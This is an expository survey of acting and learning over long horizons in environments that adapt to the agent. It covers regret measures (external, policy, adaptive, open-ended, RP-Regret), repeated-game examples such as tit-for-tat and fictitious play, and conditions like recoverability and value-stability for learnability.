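# Acting well over long horizons when the environment adapts to the agent

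## What it means for an environment to adapt to the agent

An adaptive environment is one whose response at each step may depend on what the agent did earlier. Opponents, business partners, markets and people who learn are adaptive environments for anyone who deals with them repeatedly. An action in such an environment brings an immediate reward and also changes how the environment responds to later actions, so the action that looks best today can be a poor choice over a year. Researchers in three fields have studied this problem using overlapping definitions: online learning (the study of algorithms that make repeated decisions and learn from the results), the theory of repeated games, and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

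Search advertising is an ordinary example. Showing more ads on a results page raises revenue in the short term, but users who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore all ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this effect and then cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years, which benefited both users and the business.

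### Basic vocabulary

An agent is anything that chooses actions. At each step (in a game, each round), it picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number measuring how good that step was for the agent. The history is the full list of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, for every history, including ones that never come up.

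*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) describes the setting with two sets of probabilities. After a history h, the policy π takes action a with probability π(a | h). The environment μ then returns x, an observation together with a reward, with probability μ(x | h, a). Multiplying these probabilities across steps gives the probability of any sequence of events. The dependence of μ on h represents all of the environment's adaptation to past actions.

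The horizon is the number of steps over which performance counts, written T when it is finite. Average reward is the total reward divided by the number of steps, or the limit of that ratio when the horizon is infinite. If the ratio never settles, theorists use the highest or lowest level it keeps coming back to. Discounted reward is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

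The choice between these measures matters a lot here. Under average reward with an infinite horizon, a thousand bad steps at the start matter only if they reduce later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, those steps determine nearly all of the total. Online learning papers usually state the objective as minimising losses instead of maximising rewards, which only changes the sign.

### Three ways an environment can change

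Some environments change, but not in response to the agent. The weather varies from day to day, but carrying an umbrella yesterday has no influence on whether it rains today. Such an environment is called oblivious. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives the exact condition. The loss at step t is written as a function of all the actions through step t, and the environment is oblivious if replacing the earlier actions, while keeping the current one, never changes that loss.

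Other environments respond to past actions, as search users do. The Google study, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), in effect tested Arora and colleagues' condition directly. It gave one group of users a changed ad system for a long period, then put that group and the control group back on identical systems, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from past treatment. The two groups still clicked at different rates. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click drifted towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. The study traces the direction of the drift to the quality of the ads that users had previously seen or clicked.

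An environment may also respond to the agent's policy, because it can observe or predict that policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Suppose a carmaker compares careful with aggressive driving by having each car pick a style at random every day. Other drivers don't know the day's style and treat the car the same either way, so careful driving presumably wins because fewer accidents make up for slower trips. Then the company sells careful cars in large numbers. Drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, and start cutting them off and denying them right of way. Trips become much longer than in the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trial was a good experiment on actions, but it could not measure the effect of a careful policy that everybody knows about.

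Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that markets, institutions and the users of recommendation systems can respond in the same way. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) give the example of a government that sets tax rates while citizens move to wherever the rates suit them.

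The line between responding to past actions and responding to a policy is not always clear. A driver who has met fifty careful cars has seen only their actions, but knows their policy well enough to respond to it. The distinction matters when the environment can respond before the agent has acted, for example because the agent's program is public. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) considers environments that simulate the agent and respond to its hypothetical behaviour. Nguyen-Tang and Arora cover both cases in one formalism, in which the agent chooses a policy for each episode and the opponent's response is a function of all the policies so far, including the current one.

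### A repeated game as a running example

In a repeated game the same players play the same game round after round. They choose at the same time and then see each other's choices. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, use a small game that is enough to show most of the difficulties. The agent picks a1 or a2, its partner picks b1, b2 or b3, and the agent's payoffs (rewards, in the language of games) are:

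| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **a2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The agent does well if the two of them match, on a1 and b1 or on a2 and b2. With b3 the partner plays safe, and the agent gets 1 whatever it does. The agent knows this table. What it may not know is the partner's policy, and here are three that the partner could have:

- The unforgiving partner plays b1 until the agent first plays a2, and from then on plays b3 forever.
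- The short-memory partner looks only at the agent's last three actions, matches them if they were all the same, and plays b3 if they were mixed.
- The partner using fictitious play best-responds to the frequencies with which the agent has played a1 and a2 since the start.

(For fictitious play, assume that the partner receives the same payoffs as the agent. It then plays b1 as long as a1 is ahead in the count and b2 as long as a2 is ahead.)

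Suppose each partner opens with b1, and the agent plays a1 for 100 rounds and then switches permanently to a2. With all three partners, the agent earns 2 in each of the first 100 rounds and 0 in round 101. After that, it earns 1 per round forever with the unforgiving partner. With the short-memory partner, it earns 1 for two rounds and then 2 again. Under fictitious play, it earns 0 from round 101 through round 200 because a1 is still ahead in the count. The count is tied in round 201, and the agent earns 2 again from round 202.

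### Planning against a known rule

If the agent knows the partner's rule, it has nothing left to learn. Ryabko and Hutter describe what remains as the purely computational problem of finding the policy with the highest value in the known environment. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) makes the same reduction for games with several players. It treats the other players' policies, once given, as part of the environment, which leaves a single-agent planning problem.

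The standard way to solve such a problem requires a state, a summary of the past that is sufficient to predict the results of each action. The full history is always sufficient, so with a finite horizon the agent can work backwards. It finds the best last action for every history that could precede it, uses those values to find the best action one round earlier, and continues to the first round. In a finite game, this procedure always finds a best policy.

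The problem with using the full history is its size. Each round of the example has 2 × 3 = 6 possible outcomes, so there are 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, possible histories of 20 rounds. In general no smaller summary is enough, as Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, because an arbitrary environment may depend on any detail of the past.

Particular rules are often much easier to plan against. If the partner's policy depends on only the last κ rounds, those rounds can serve as the state. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves this reduction in detail. For κ = 3 there are 216 states (and only 8 for the short-memory partner above, who ignores its own past choices), though the number still grows exponentially with κ. Planning can also be easy when the partner has a long memory. The unforgiving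 partner remembers every round, but the planner needs only one bit, which records whether the agent has ever played a2. For fictitious play, two counts are enough, and an agent that knows its partner uses that rule can plan how to steer it. The difficulty of planning therefore depends on how many kinds of history the rule distinguishes, and a long memory does not by itself make that number large.

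Planning one action at a time breaks down when the environment responds to the policy itself. Bell and colleagues give a numerical case that fits the self-driving car. Let p be the probability with which the car's policy drives assertively, and suppose that other drivers know p. An assertive action earns 10p on average and a careful action earns 5 + 10p. Careful driving is thus better by 5 on every single occasion, whatever the car's reputation. But the average reward of the policy as a whole is

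p · 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest at p = 1. The always-assertive policy earns 10 and the always-careful one earns 5. An agent that holds its reputation constant while it compares actions ends up with half of what it could have had. The problem is still well defined, because Bell and colleagues show that a best policy exists whenever rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. The agent just has to compare whole policies.

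### Learning an unknown rule

An agent that does not know the rule has to learn it by acting. In an oblivious environment, this is fairly harmless. A forecaster who gets Tuesday's weather wrong learns something about the weather without affecting Wednesday's.

In an adaptive environment, every trial informs the agent and also changes what it is testing. The agent in the earlier example has played a1 for 100 rounds and now tries a2 once, receiving 0. All three partners would have produced this same history, so the agent cannot tell which one it faces, though its best next move depends on this. If it returns to a1, the partner using fictitious play continues with b1. The other two both answer with b3, and the agent cannot tell them apart for three rounds, until the a2 drops out of the short-memory partner's view. The agent learns only then whether its experiment lost it a few points or half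 of its income for the rest of the game. In the worse case, it learns this too late to use it, because the trial has already changed how the partner behaves.

Companies with millions of users can partly avoid this problem. At Google, Hohnhold and colleagues ran a second experiment alongside the main one, assigning a fresh random set of users to the new ad system each day. Those users had lived almost entirely under the old system, so comparing them with the long-term group on any given day showed the effect of longer exposure. This works because each user is more or less a separate copy of the environment, and the company can use some copies to measure that effect. It would not have worked for the carmaker's trial, because all the drivers share one reputation of the car. An agent with a single partner has no control group either. It sees one course of events and must infer what another policy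 would have led to, so regret, the usual measure of success in online learning, must be used with care in these settings.

### What a longer horizon changes

The more rounds remain, the more an agent loses from a mistake and gains from a discovery. Suppose an agent earning 2 per round with the unforgiving partner tries a2 with T rounds left. It loses 2 in that round and 1 in each later round, for a total of T + 1, or about half of everything it could still have earned. Suppose instead that an agent has been alternating between a1 and a2 against the short-memory partner, which plays b3 every time, so the agent earns 1 per round. If the agent sticks to a1, the partner switches to b1 after three rounds and the agent gains T − 3. That gain is zero with three rounds left, but with a thousand left it nearly doubles the agent's earnings. An agent that doesn't know its partner's rule can't tell whether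 an experiment will lead to a loss like the first or a gain like the second.

On online platforms, long-run effects reverse short-run ones less often than the examples suggest. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, most of whom thought that effects rarely change sign over time. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. But most of the reversals listed in the paper took longer than two months. When Facebook began to send only relevant notifications, people at first spent less time on the site, but after a year they spent more. A group of Facebook users whose feed lacked some of the usual quality filters saw about 0.4% more posts after one month but was less active after two years. Effects can also grow without changing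 sign. At Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

Typical experiments on these platforms last between three days and three months, so many would end before such effects appear. The right length for a trial depends on how fast the environment responds, which the agent does not know. With fictitious play, a trial of a2 produces only zeros until it has lasted longer than the preceding run of a1, so after 1,000 rounds of a1 it must last more than 1,000 rounds.

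## How to measure success when the past would have gone differently

Regret compares the reward an agent received with the reward it would have received by acting differently. Computing it requires deciding which alternatives to consider and how the environment would have behaved under them. An oblivious environment would have behaved the same way, but an adaptive one would have responded differently, and definitions of regret differ mainly in how much of that difference they include.

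### External regret and policy regret

Arora and colleagues represent the environment by a list of functions, one per round, that are fixed before play begins. In terms of rewards, uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) is the reward in round t if the agent's actions so far were a₁, …, aₜ. The environment can still be fully adaptive, because each function assigns a reward to every possible past. Let a₁, …, a_T be the actions that the agent really played in T rounds, and let y be any single action. Then

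external regret = max over y of Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, y) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

policy regret = max over y of Σₜ uₜ(y, …, y) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

where the sums run from t = 1 to T. (If the agent randomises, expected values replace the totals.) Both formulas subtract the agent's actual total. In external regret, y replaces only the current action, and the history before it remains the agent's own. In policy regret, y replaces every action from round 1, so the environment responds to y throughout. The formulas agree if the environment is oblivious, since uₜ then depends on only the current action. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, which means that the regret per round goes to zero.

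*Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) discusses a simple adaptive case, in which the agent incurs a loss whenever it changes its action. If two actions are otherwise equally good and each change adds 1 to the loss, an agent that alternates between them for 1,000 rounds changes 999 times and loses 999. It would have lost nothing by sticking to either action, so its policy regret is 999. Its external regret is only 500, because that formula adds 1 to the fixed action's loss whenever the agent's previous action was the other one.

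The gap can be much larger. In the repeated game above with the unforgiving partner, an agent that plays a1 for 100 rounds and a2 for the next 900 earns 1,099. The partner plays b1 for 101 rounds and b3 for 899. Against those moves, constant a1 would have earned 202 + 899 = 1,101, so the external regret is 2. But if the agent had stuck to a1, the partner would never have left b1, and the agent would have earned 2,000. Its policy regret is therefore 901. If the game continues for a million rounds, the external regret is still 2, while the policy regret grows by 1 in every round.

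### Why external regret loses its meaning

According to Arora and colleagues, the comparison in external regret would require the agent to play y secretly while the environment kept reacting to the actions a₁, …, a_T. No agent can do that, so it is unclear why anyone should judge an agent by this comparison.

Under this comparison, an agent can also have low regret while earning little. It can reduce its regret by raising its own reward or by lowering what every alternative would have earned. Suppose that after a certain action, all actions earn nothing in the next round. An agent that keeps playing this action earns nothing after the first round, but no fixed action would have earned anything with the same history either, so the regret stops growing. As Arora and colleagues put it, such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Similarly, once the unforgiving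 partner plays b3, both of the agent's actions earn 1, and external regret can no longer grow.

An algorithm can also end up in this position without looking for such actions. EXP3 is a standard algorithm for choosing among k options when the agent sees only the result of the option it picked. It keeps a probability for each option. Its external regret grows only like √T, even in an adaptive environment. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent that copies EXP3's calculations and sets each option's loss equal to the probability EXP3 currently gives it. The probabilities even out, so EXP3 keeps losing about 1/k per round. If the agent always picked the same option instead, the copied calculations would move probability away from that option, and the loss per round would go to zero. EXP3 therefore has linear policy regret here, despite its low external regret.

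The economists Schlag and Zapechelnyuk made the same criticism of regret minimisation in *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games* (2012). They also found that no strategy can guarantee low regret under a corrected measure. This helps explain why external regret has remained the standard. Known algorithms keep it sublinear against any opponent, and an agent that knows the payoff table can compute it from the record of play. Policy regret can't be computed from that record alone, because it depends on how the opponent would have responded to actions the agent never took.

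### Tit-for-tat and the prisoner's dilemma

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use the iterated prisoner's dilemma to show what players can lose by minimising external regret. The agent's payoffs are as follows, and the partner's are the mirror image:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 0.6 | 0 |
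| **Agent defects** | 1 | 0.2 |

In any single round, defecting yields 0.4 more than cooperating if the partner cooperates and 0.2 more if the partner defects. With the partner's moves held fixed, each act of cooperation adds at least 0.2 to the agent's regret relative to constant defection. An agent can therefore keep its external regret sublinear only if the share of rounds in which it cooperates goes to zero. If both players do this, they defect in almost every round, and each player's average reward approaches 0.2 per round.

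Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and each earn 0.6 per round, three times what they would earn if both defected. But over T rounds each has an external regret of 0.4T, because constant defection would earn 1 per round if the partner still cooperated every time. Over 1,000 rounds, the regret is 400. A player that actually defected in all 1,000 rounds would earn 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each later round, for a total of 200.8 instead of 600.

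Liu and colleagues propose Repeated Policy Regret (RP-Regret), a measure that includes the partner's reaction. A player that defects before the last round gains 0.4 at once, but its tit-for-tat partner defects in the next round. If the player cooperates again in that round, it earns 0 instead of 0.6, for a net loss of 0.2. If it keeps defecting, it earns 0.2 instead of 0.6 in each later round, so it breaks even after two rounds of defecting and is behind after three. The only profitable deviation is to defect in the final round, which gains 0.4. Two tit-for-tat players therefore have a total RP-Regret of at most 0.4, however long they play.

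Low RP-Regret is compatible with cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. Two players who defect in every round, regardless of what has happened, also have zero RP-Regret, because neither could do better against the other. Policy regret also gives the right result for two tit-for-tat players. It is zero because constant cooperation earns the same 0.6 per round and constant defection earns about 0.2. RP-Regret differs from policy regret by considering a larger set of alternatives.

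### Expert strategies, early mistakes and changing alternatives

Loftin and Oliehoek compare the agent with a set E of expert strategies. An expert can be a constant action, but it can also be a strategy that responds to the partner, such as tit-for-tat. Write V(π, φ) for the long-run average reward of an agent with strategy π whose partner has strategy φ. Then

adaptive regret = max over e in E of V(e, φ) − V(π, φ).

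As in policy regret, the partner's rule φ stays the same while its moves may change. (Elsewhere in online learning, "adaptive regret" means the largest external regret over any stretch of rounds, which is a different thing.)

The experts in this comparison start in round 1, so adaptive regret includes all the lasting effects of an early mistake. With the unforgiving partner, an agent that has tried a2 once has an adaptive regret of 1, and nothing it does later can reduce this. That is a harsh standard for an agent that had no way of knowing the partner's rule. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore define a more lenient one. Let V(e, φ | h) be the long-run average reward if expert e takes over after history h. Then

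open-ended regret = max over e in E of [inf over h of V(e, φ | h)] − V(π, φ),

where inf means the greatest lower bound over all finite histories. It is as if an adversary chose the agent's actions for some finite number of rounds and then handed over to the expert. With the unforgiving partner, the adversary would play a2, after which both constant actions earn 1 per round. The agent that tried a2 also earns 1 per round in the long run, so its open-ended regret is 0. An agent that never plays a2 earns 2, and its open-ended regret is −1. Negative values can occur because the experts start from a worst-case history that the agent itself may never reach.

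A value of 0 does not prove that the agent made no avoidable mistake, because an agent that knew the partner's rule and played a2 anyway also gets 0.

Another compromise limits how much of the opponent's reaction counts. In the k-adaptive regret of *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (2011), the imagined opponent repeats the real opponent's moves, except that it reacts to the alternative within windows of at most k + 1 rounds. With k = 0 it doesn't react, and with unlimited k it reacts fully. A larger k makes the measure more meaningful but harder to minimise. Liu and colleagues point out that this opponent forgets the history every k + 1 rounds, whereas an opponent in an ordinary repeated game remembers all of it.

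RP-Regret has no such window. Let J(π₁, …, π_T; φ₁, …, φ_T) be the agent's expected total reward if it uses strategy πₜ in round t and its partner uses φₜ. In terms of rewards,

RP-Regret = max over (π̂₁, …, π̂_T) in C of J(π̂₁, …, π̂_T; φ₁, …, φ_T) − J(π₁, …, π_T; φ₁, …, φ_T).

Each π̂ₜ is a complete strategy, so the alternative can respond to the partner's moves, and it can change from round to round. The partner's strategy may also change over time. The formula holds the sequence of strategies φ₁, …, φ_T fixed and recomputes the moves they would have produced. C is the set of permitted alternatives. Liu and colleagues have to restrict it because otherwise no agent can be guaranteed sublinear RP-Regret, as a later section explains.

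### When an agent can keep both external and policy regret low

Policy regret looks like the stricter of the two original measures, so one might expect that an agent with low policy regret also has low external regret. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that this is false. In their counterexample, the agent plays 0 or 1 in each round, and its reward depends on its last m actions, including the current one. For m = 3, the rewards are:

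- 1/2 if the agent played 1 in the two previous rounds and plays 1 again
- 1 if it played 1 in the two previous rounds and now plays 0
- 0 in all other cases

A seller with a good reputation might double a day's profit by cheating once, but customers would then stay away for two days, even if the seller was honest again.

Always playing 1 earns 1/2 per round, the most any policy can earn in the long run, so its policy regret is zero. Its external regret is 1/2 per round, because playing 0 after a history of ones would earn 1 every time. Repeating the cycle 1, 1, 0 earns 1 every third round and nothing in between, for an average of 1/3. No fixed action would have earned more with the same history, so external regret is zero, but policy regret is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 per round. No sequence of actions does well by both measures, because low policy regret requires the agent to play 1 almost always,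 and almost every one of those rounds adds 1/2 to its external regret.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue that such conflicts may not arise in practice if the environment is another player pursuing its own interests. They prove a result for players whose learning algorithms are stable, meaning that changing the last m moves an algorithm has seen has little effect on its action probabilities. Over T rounds, these effects must add up to at most S(T), where S(T) is sublinear. EXP3 is stable, and so is multiplicative weights, an algorithm that gradually shifts probability towards actions that have done well. Both change their probabilities by about 1/√T per round, so changing m moves shifts them by about m/√T, which adds up to about m√T over T rounds.

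If both players use stable algorithms with sublinear external regret, each also has sublinear policy regret. The proof splits what the agent could have gained from an alternative into two parts. The agent's external regret bounds the first part, which is the gain against the opponent's actual strategy. The second part comes from the opponent's reaction, and stability bounds it by a constant times S(T).

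The result is weaker than it sounds, because it uses a modified definition of policy regret. In round t, the agent is compared with one that has played y for only the last m rounds and has the same history before that. This makes no difference if the environment's memory is no longer than m rounds. But multiplicative weights and EXP3 learn from the whole game, and their strategies hardly change in m rounds. The modified regret therefore leaves out how they would behave after thousands of rounds of y, although an agent can sometimes gain a lot by slowly steering such a learner towards play that gives the agent its Stackelberg value, as a later section discusses. Liu and colleagues similarly object that the stability assumption restricts how strongly opponents can adapt.

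*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* also describes where play ends up. If all players have sublinear external regret, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by switching to a constant action if the others carried on as before. The paper defines a policy equilibrium similarly, except that the other player reacts to the switch, and proves that average play approaches the set of these equilibria if both players have sublinear policy regret. Every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a policy equilibrium, but the reverse is not true. For example, cooperation between two tit-for-tat players is only a policy equilibrium. It isn't a coarse correlated equilibrium because a player that switched to defection would gain 0.4 per round if its partner carried on cooperating. In fact the partner would start to defect, and the switch would lose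 0.4 per round.

### What the benchmarks leave out

A comparison with constant actions can set a very low standard. Suppose the partner in the game with actions a1 and a2 expects the agent to alternate between them. The partner opens with b1, then plays b2 after a1 and b1 after a2. An agent that always plays a1 earns 2 in the first round and then nothing. Always playing a2 would earn nothing, so the agent's policy regret is zero. But the agent would have earned 2 in every round by alternating, starting with a1.

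In 2012, Arora and colleagues extended policy regret to alternatives that change their action up to s times, where s does not grow with T, and to alternatives that replace each of the agent's actions according to a fixed rule, such as playing a2 wherever the agent played a1. Neither extension helps here, because alternating requires a change in every round, and a fixed replacement for a1 only turns one constant sequence into another. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues left open the question of more complicated alternatives in games.

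The table below gives the long-run regret per round in three of the cases above: the agent that played a2 with the unforgiving partner, two tit-for-tat players, and an agent that always plays a1 with the partner that expects alternation. The experts for adaptive and open-ended regret are the constant actions, and the alternatives for RP-Regret are unrestricted.

| | Unforgiving partner | Tit-for-tat | Partner expecting alternation |
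|---|---|---|---|
| **External regret** | 0 | 0.4 | 2 |
| **Policy regret** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Adaptive regret** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Open-ended regret** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **RP-Regret** | 1 | 0 | 2 |

External regret is high in the last column, but it does not help find a better policy, because the best fixed action it uses for comparison is a2, and an agent that played a2 throughout would have earned nothing. Adaptive and open-ended regret would both rise to 2 if E included an expert that alternates, so how high a standard they set depends on which experts are in E.

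Adaptive and open-ended regret also leave out any loss that ends after finitely many rounds, because they average over an infinite horizon. Suppose an agent playing with the partner that uses fictitious play switches permanently from a1 to a2 after 1,000 rounds, and so earns nothing for the next 1,000. Its long-run average is still 2, and both regrets are zero. But if the game ends after 5,000 rounds, the switch has reduced the agent's total earnings by a fifth.

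Success is also hard to measure when the environment responds to the policy itself. In the self-driving car example of Bell and colleagues, the always-careful car appears to have no regret if the other drivers' beliefs are held fixed, although the always-assertive car earns 5 more on average. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines regret in a way that can account for such responses. It treats the opponent's response as a function of the agent's last m policies, and compares the agent's results with those of the best fixed policy, given the response the opponent would have settled on after facing that policy for m episodes. By that standard, the careful car has a regret of 5 per episode.

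## Environments that never forgive an early mistake

Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret in every adaptive environment. Any algorithm has some action y that it plays first with probability p > 0. In their environment, the loss is 0 in the first round, and in every later round it is 1 if the agent started with y and 0 otherwise. The agent's later actions don't affect its loss, so its expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1). Playing any other action throughout would have given zero loss, so its policy regret is also p(T − 1), which grows linearly with T. Its external regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in any given round.

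An algorithm with k actions can randomise its first move evenly, so that p is only 1/k for each action. This doesn't help much, because another possible environment has the opposite rule: the agent loses 1 in every later round unless it started with the action it was least likely to choose. The agent then loses at least (1 − 1/k)(T − 1) on average. With ten actions, that is 90% of the worst possible total.

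Each of these environments is trivial for an agent that already knows it, but an agent that doesn't must choose its first action without any evidence and can't correct that choice later.

### Two partners with opposite rules

The same thing happens in the running example. Loftin and Oliehoek pair the unforgiving partner, which plays b3 forever once the agent has played a2, with its mirror image. The mirror image plays b2 until the agent first plays a1, and then b3 forever. An agent that knows which partner it has earns 2 per round with either. An agent that doesn't know must start with a1 or a2, and either move permanently reduces its earnings with one of the partners to 1 per round.

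Suppose the agent plays a1 first with probability q. Its long-run average is at most 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q with the unforgiving partner, and at most q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q with the mirror image. These bounds add up to 3, so the agent can't guarantee more than 3/2. It gets 3/2 by choosing its first action with a fair coin and repeating that action, and its adaptive regret is then 1/2 with both partners.

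One partner opens with b1 and the other with b2, so the agent quickly learns which one it has. But the players move at the same time, so this information comes one move too late. Loftin and Oliehoek admit that such partners may seem unrealistic when both sides want to cooperate, but they find it reasonable to imagine a partner who switches to a safe option if the agent doesn't behave as expected at the start.

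*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version without a second player. In one environment, action a gives a reward of 1 per step, while taking action b even once leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other environment, a and b are swapped. Kosoy calls the bad state a trap, meaning a state that makes regret grow linearly once the agent enters it. Every algorithm, even one designed for only these two environments, has linear regret in at least one of them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, because an untried action may lead to either, which makes it risky both to try the action and to avoid it.

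### Recoverable and value-stable environments

One response is to study only environments that allow the agent to recover. Ryabko and Hutter look for the weakest recovery condition that still makes learning possible. They measure success by average reward over an infinite horizon and assume the true environment belongs to a known class. A policy is self-optimising for that class if it attains the highest possible long-run average reward in every environment in the class.

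Their first condition is recoverability. An environment is recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy can still attain the same upper limit of average reward as before. The unforgiving partner is not recoverable, because the upper limit drops from 2 to 1 once the agent has played a2.

Recoverability puts no limit on how long the recovery takes. The second condition, value-stability, adds one. Compare two agents that both know the environment from step k onwards. One has acted optimally from the beginning, and the other has just made k arbitrary moves. Let D be the amount by which the first agent out-earns the second over the next n steps. The environment is value-stable if the second agent has a policy for which

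P(D > d(k, ε) + nε) ≤ φ(n, ε)

for every ε > 0. Here d(k, ε) is the cost of recovery, which must grow more slowly than k. The function φ(n, ε) limits the probability of a worse result, and must shrink fast enough that its sum over all n is finite. The cost may depend on how many moves the agent has already made, but not on which moves they were, while φ must be the same for every past. For example, a recovery cost of √k is acceptable, so 10,000 bad steps may cost another 100. A cost of k/10 is not.

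The other two partners in the running example are value-stable. With the short-memory partner, an informed agent needs at most two rounds to get back to 2 per round. With the fictitious-play partner, it can play whichever action has the highest count and earn 2 almost immediately. It doesn't need the long trials that make this partner slow to learn about.

Ryabko and Hutter also show that any finite ergodic Markov decision process is value-stable. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is an environment whose next state depends only on the current state and action. They call an MDP ergodic if some policy visits every state again and again. Environments that the agent's actions don't affect, as in weather forecasting, are value-stable too.

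A simplified version of one of their constructions shows how recoverability and value-stability differ. Suppose an agent in a building can earn 1 per step on the ground floor and nothing on any other floor. If it can move only by stairs, one floor per step, then after climbing k floors it needs k steps to return and earns nothing on the way. This environment is recoverable but not value-stable. Adding a lift that returns to the ground floor in one step makes it value-stable.

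### How one policy can learn every environment on a list

Ryabko and Hutter's main theorem is that every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimising policy. A class is countable if its environments can be written in a list, possibly an infinite one. Ryabko and Hutter proved the theorem in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* (2006), and their 2008 paper added the results on recoverable and unforgiving environments.

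The proof constructs the policy. If all the environments are deterministic, it works roughly as follows:

1. Take the first environment on the list that is consistent with the history so far, and call it the hypothesis. Act optimally for it until the average reward is close to the best value possible in that environment.
2. Find the first environment on the list with a higher best value, and act optimally for that one instead.
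3. If the average reward does not approach the higher value, discard this more optimistic environment and try the next. If it does, go back to the hypothesis, get closer to its best value than last time, and repeat the test with a smaller margin of error.
4. Whenever the history contradicts the hypothesis, discard it and return to step 1.

Suppose the list begins with a partner who always plays b3, followed by the short-memory partner. The best value is 1 against the first and 2 against the second. The agent starts with the first hypothesis and earns 1 per round. It then tests the second by playing a1 repeatedly. By the fourth round of the test, the partner plays either b1, which rules out the first hypothesis, or b3, which rules out the second.

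The repetition in step 3 cannot go on forever. If the hypothesis is true, no policy can keep raising the average above the best value for that environment, so one of the two environments must eventually conflict with the history. The agent therefore discards only finitely many wrong hypotheses before it reaches the true environment or one it can't distinguish from the true one. It still tests more optimistic hypotheses after that, but value-stability ensures that the reward lost in returning from a test becomes negligible relative to the time that has passed. The average reward therefore converges to the best value.

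In a random environment, a history rarely contradicts a hypothesis outright, so the policy compares the history's probability under the hypothesis with its probability under a weighted mixture of all environments on the list. The ratio of the first to the second always stays above some positive number for the true environment, and goes to zero for an environment that is incompatible with the truth under the policy being followed. The policy discards environments whose ratio falls below a threshold, and lowers the threshold over time so that it can't permanently exclude the true environment.

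Ryabko and Hutter prove a weaker result for environments that are only recoverable. For any countable class of them, one policy can bring its average reward arbitrarily close to the best upper limit infinitely often, whichever environment it is in. The policy cycles through the list of environments, pursuing each one's best value until it gets close or the probability test fails. Its average reward may fall a long way between these successes, as it does during every long trip upstairs in the building without a lift.

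### How much forgiveness learning requires

The reward lost during recovery must grow more slowly than k. Ryabko and Hutter show this with a family of two-action environments. In the basic environment, action a always gives a reward of 1 and action b always gives 0. In the others, numbered s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, a still gives 1, but b gives 2 once the agent has played a at least s times and has then played b more times in a row than it has played a in total. After 1,000 rounds of a, an agent has to play b about 1,000 times without reward before it can find out whether b will start to give 2.

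If the agent keeps making such attempts, its average reward in the basic environment repeatedly falls to 1/2 or below, although it could have earned 1. If it stops, there is some s for which it never discovers the reward of 2. No policy can therefore be self-optimising for the whole family, even though in each of these environments the agent loses at most about k in reward when recovering from k bad steps.

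Value-stability is not strictly necessary, however. If the basic environment is removed from the family, a self-optimising policy exists even though none of the remaining environments is value-stable. The agent can then safely persist with b, because it knows that b will eventually yield reward. So whether an environment is learnable depends partly on which other environments the agent has to consider possible.

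Value-stability doesn't guarantee that a self-optimising policy exists when the list of possible environments is uncountable. Suppose each environment is a deterministic sequence of symbols, and the agent earns 1 for each correct prediction. Every such environment is value-stable, because an agent that knows the sequence can start predicting correctly at any time. But there are uncountably many sequences, and for any deterministic policy, one of them makes every prediction wrong. The class of all computable probability distributions is countable, but a family with continuous parameters, such as all ergodic MDPs, is not. Self-optimising policies do exist for finite ergodic MDPs, so countability isn't always necessary, and Ryabko and Hutter leave open what could replace it.

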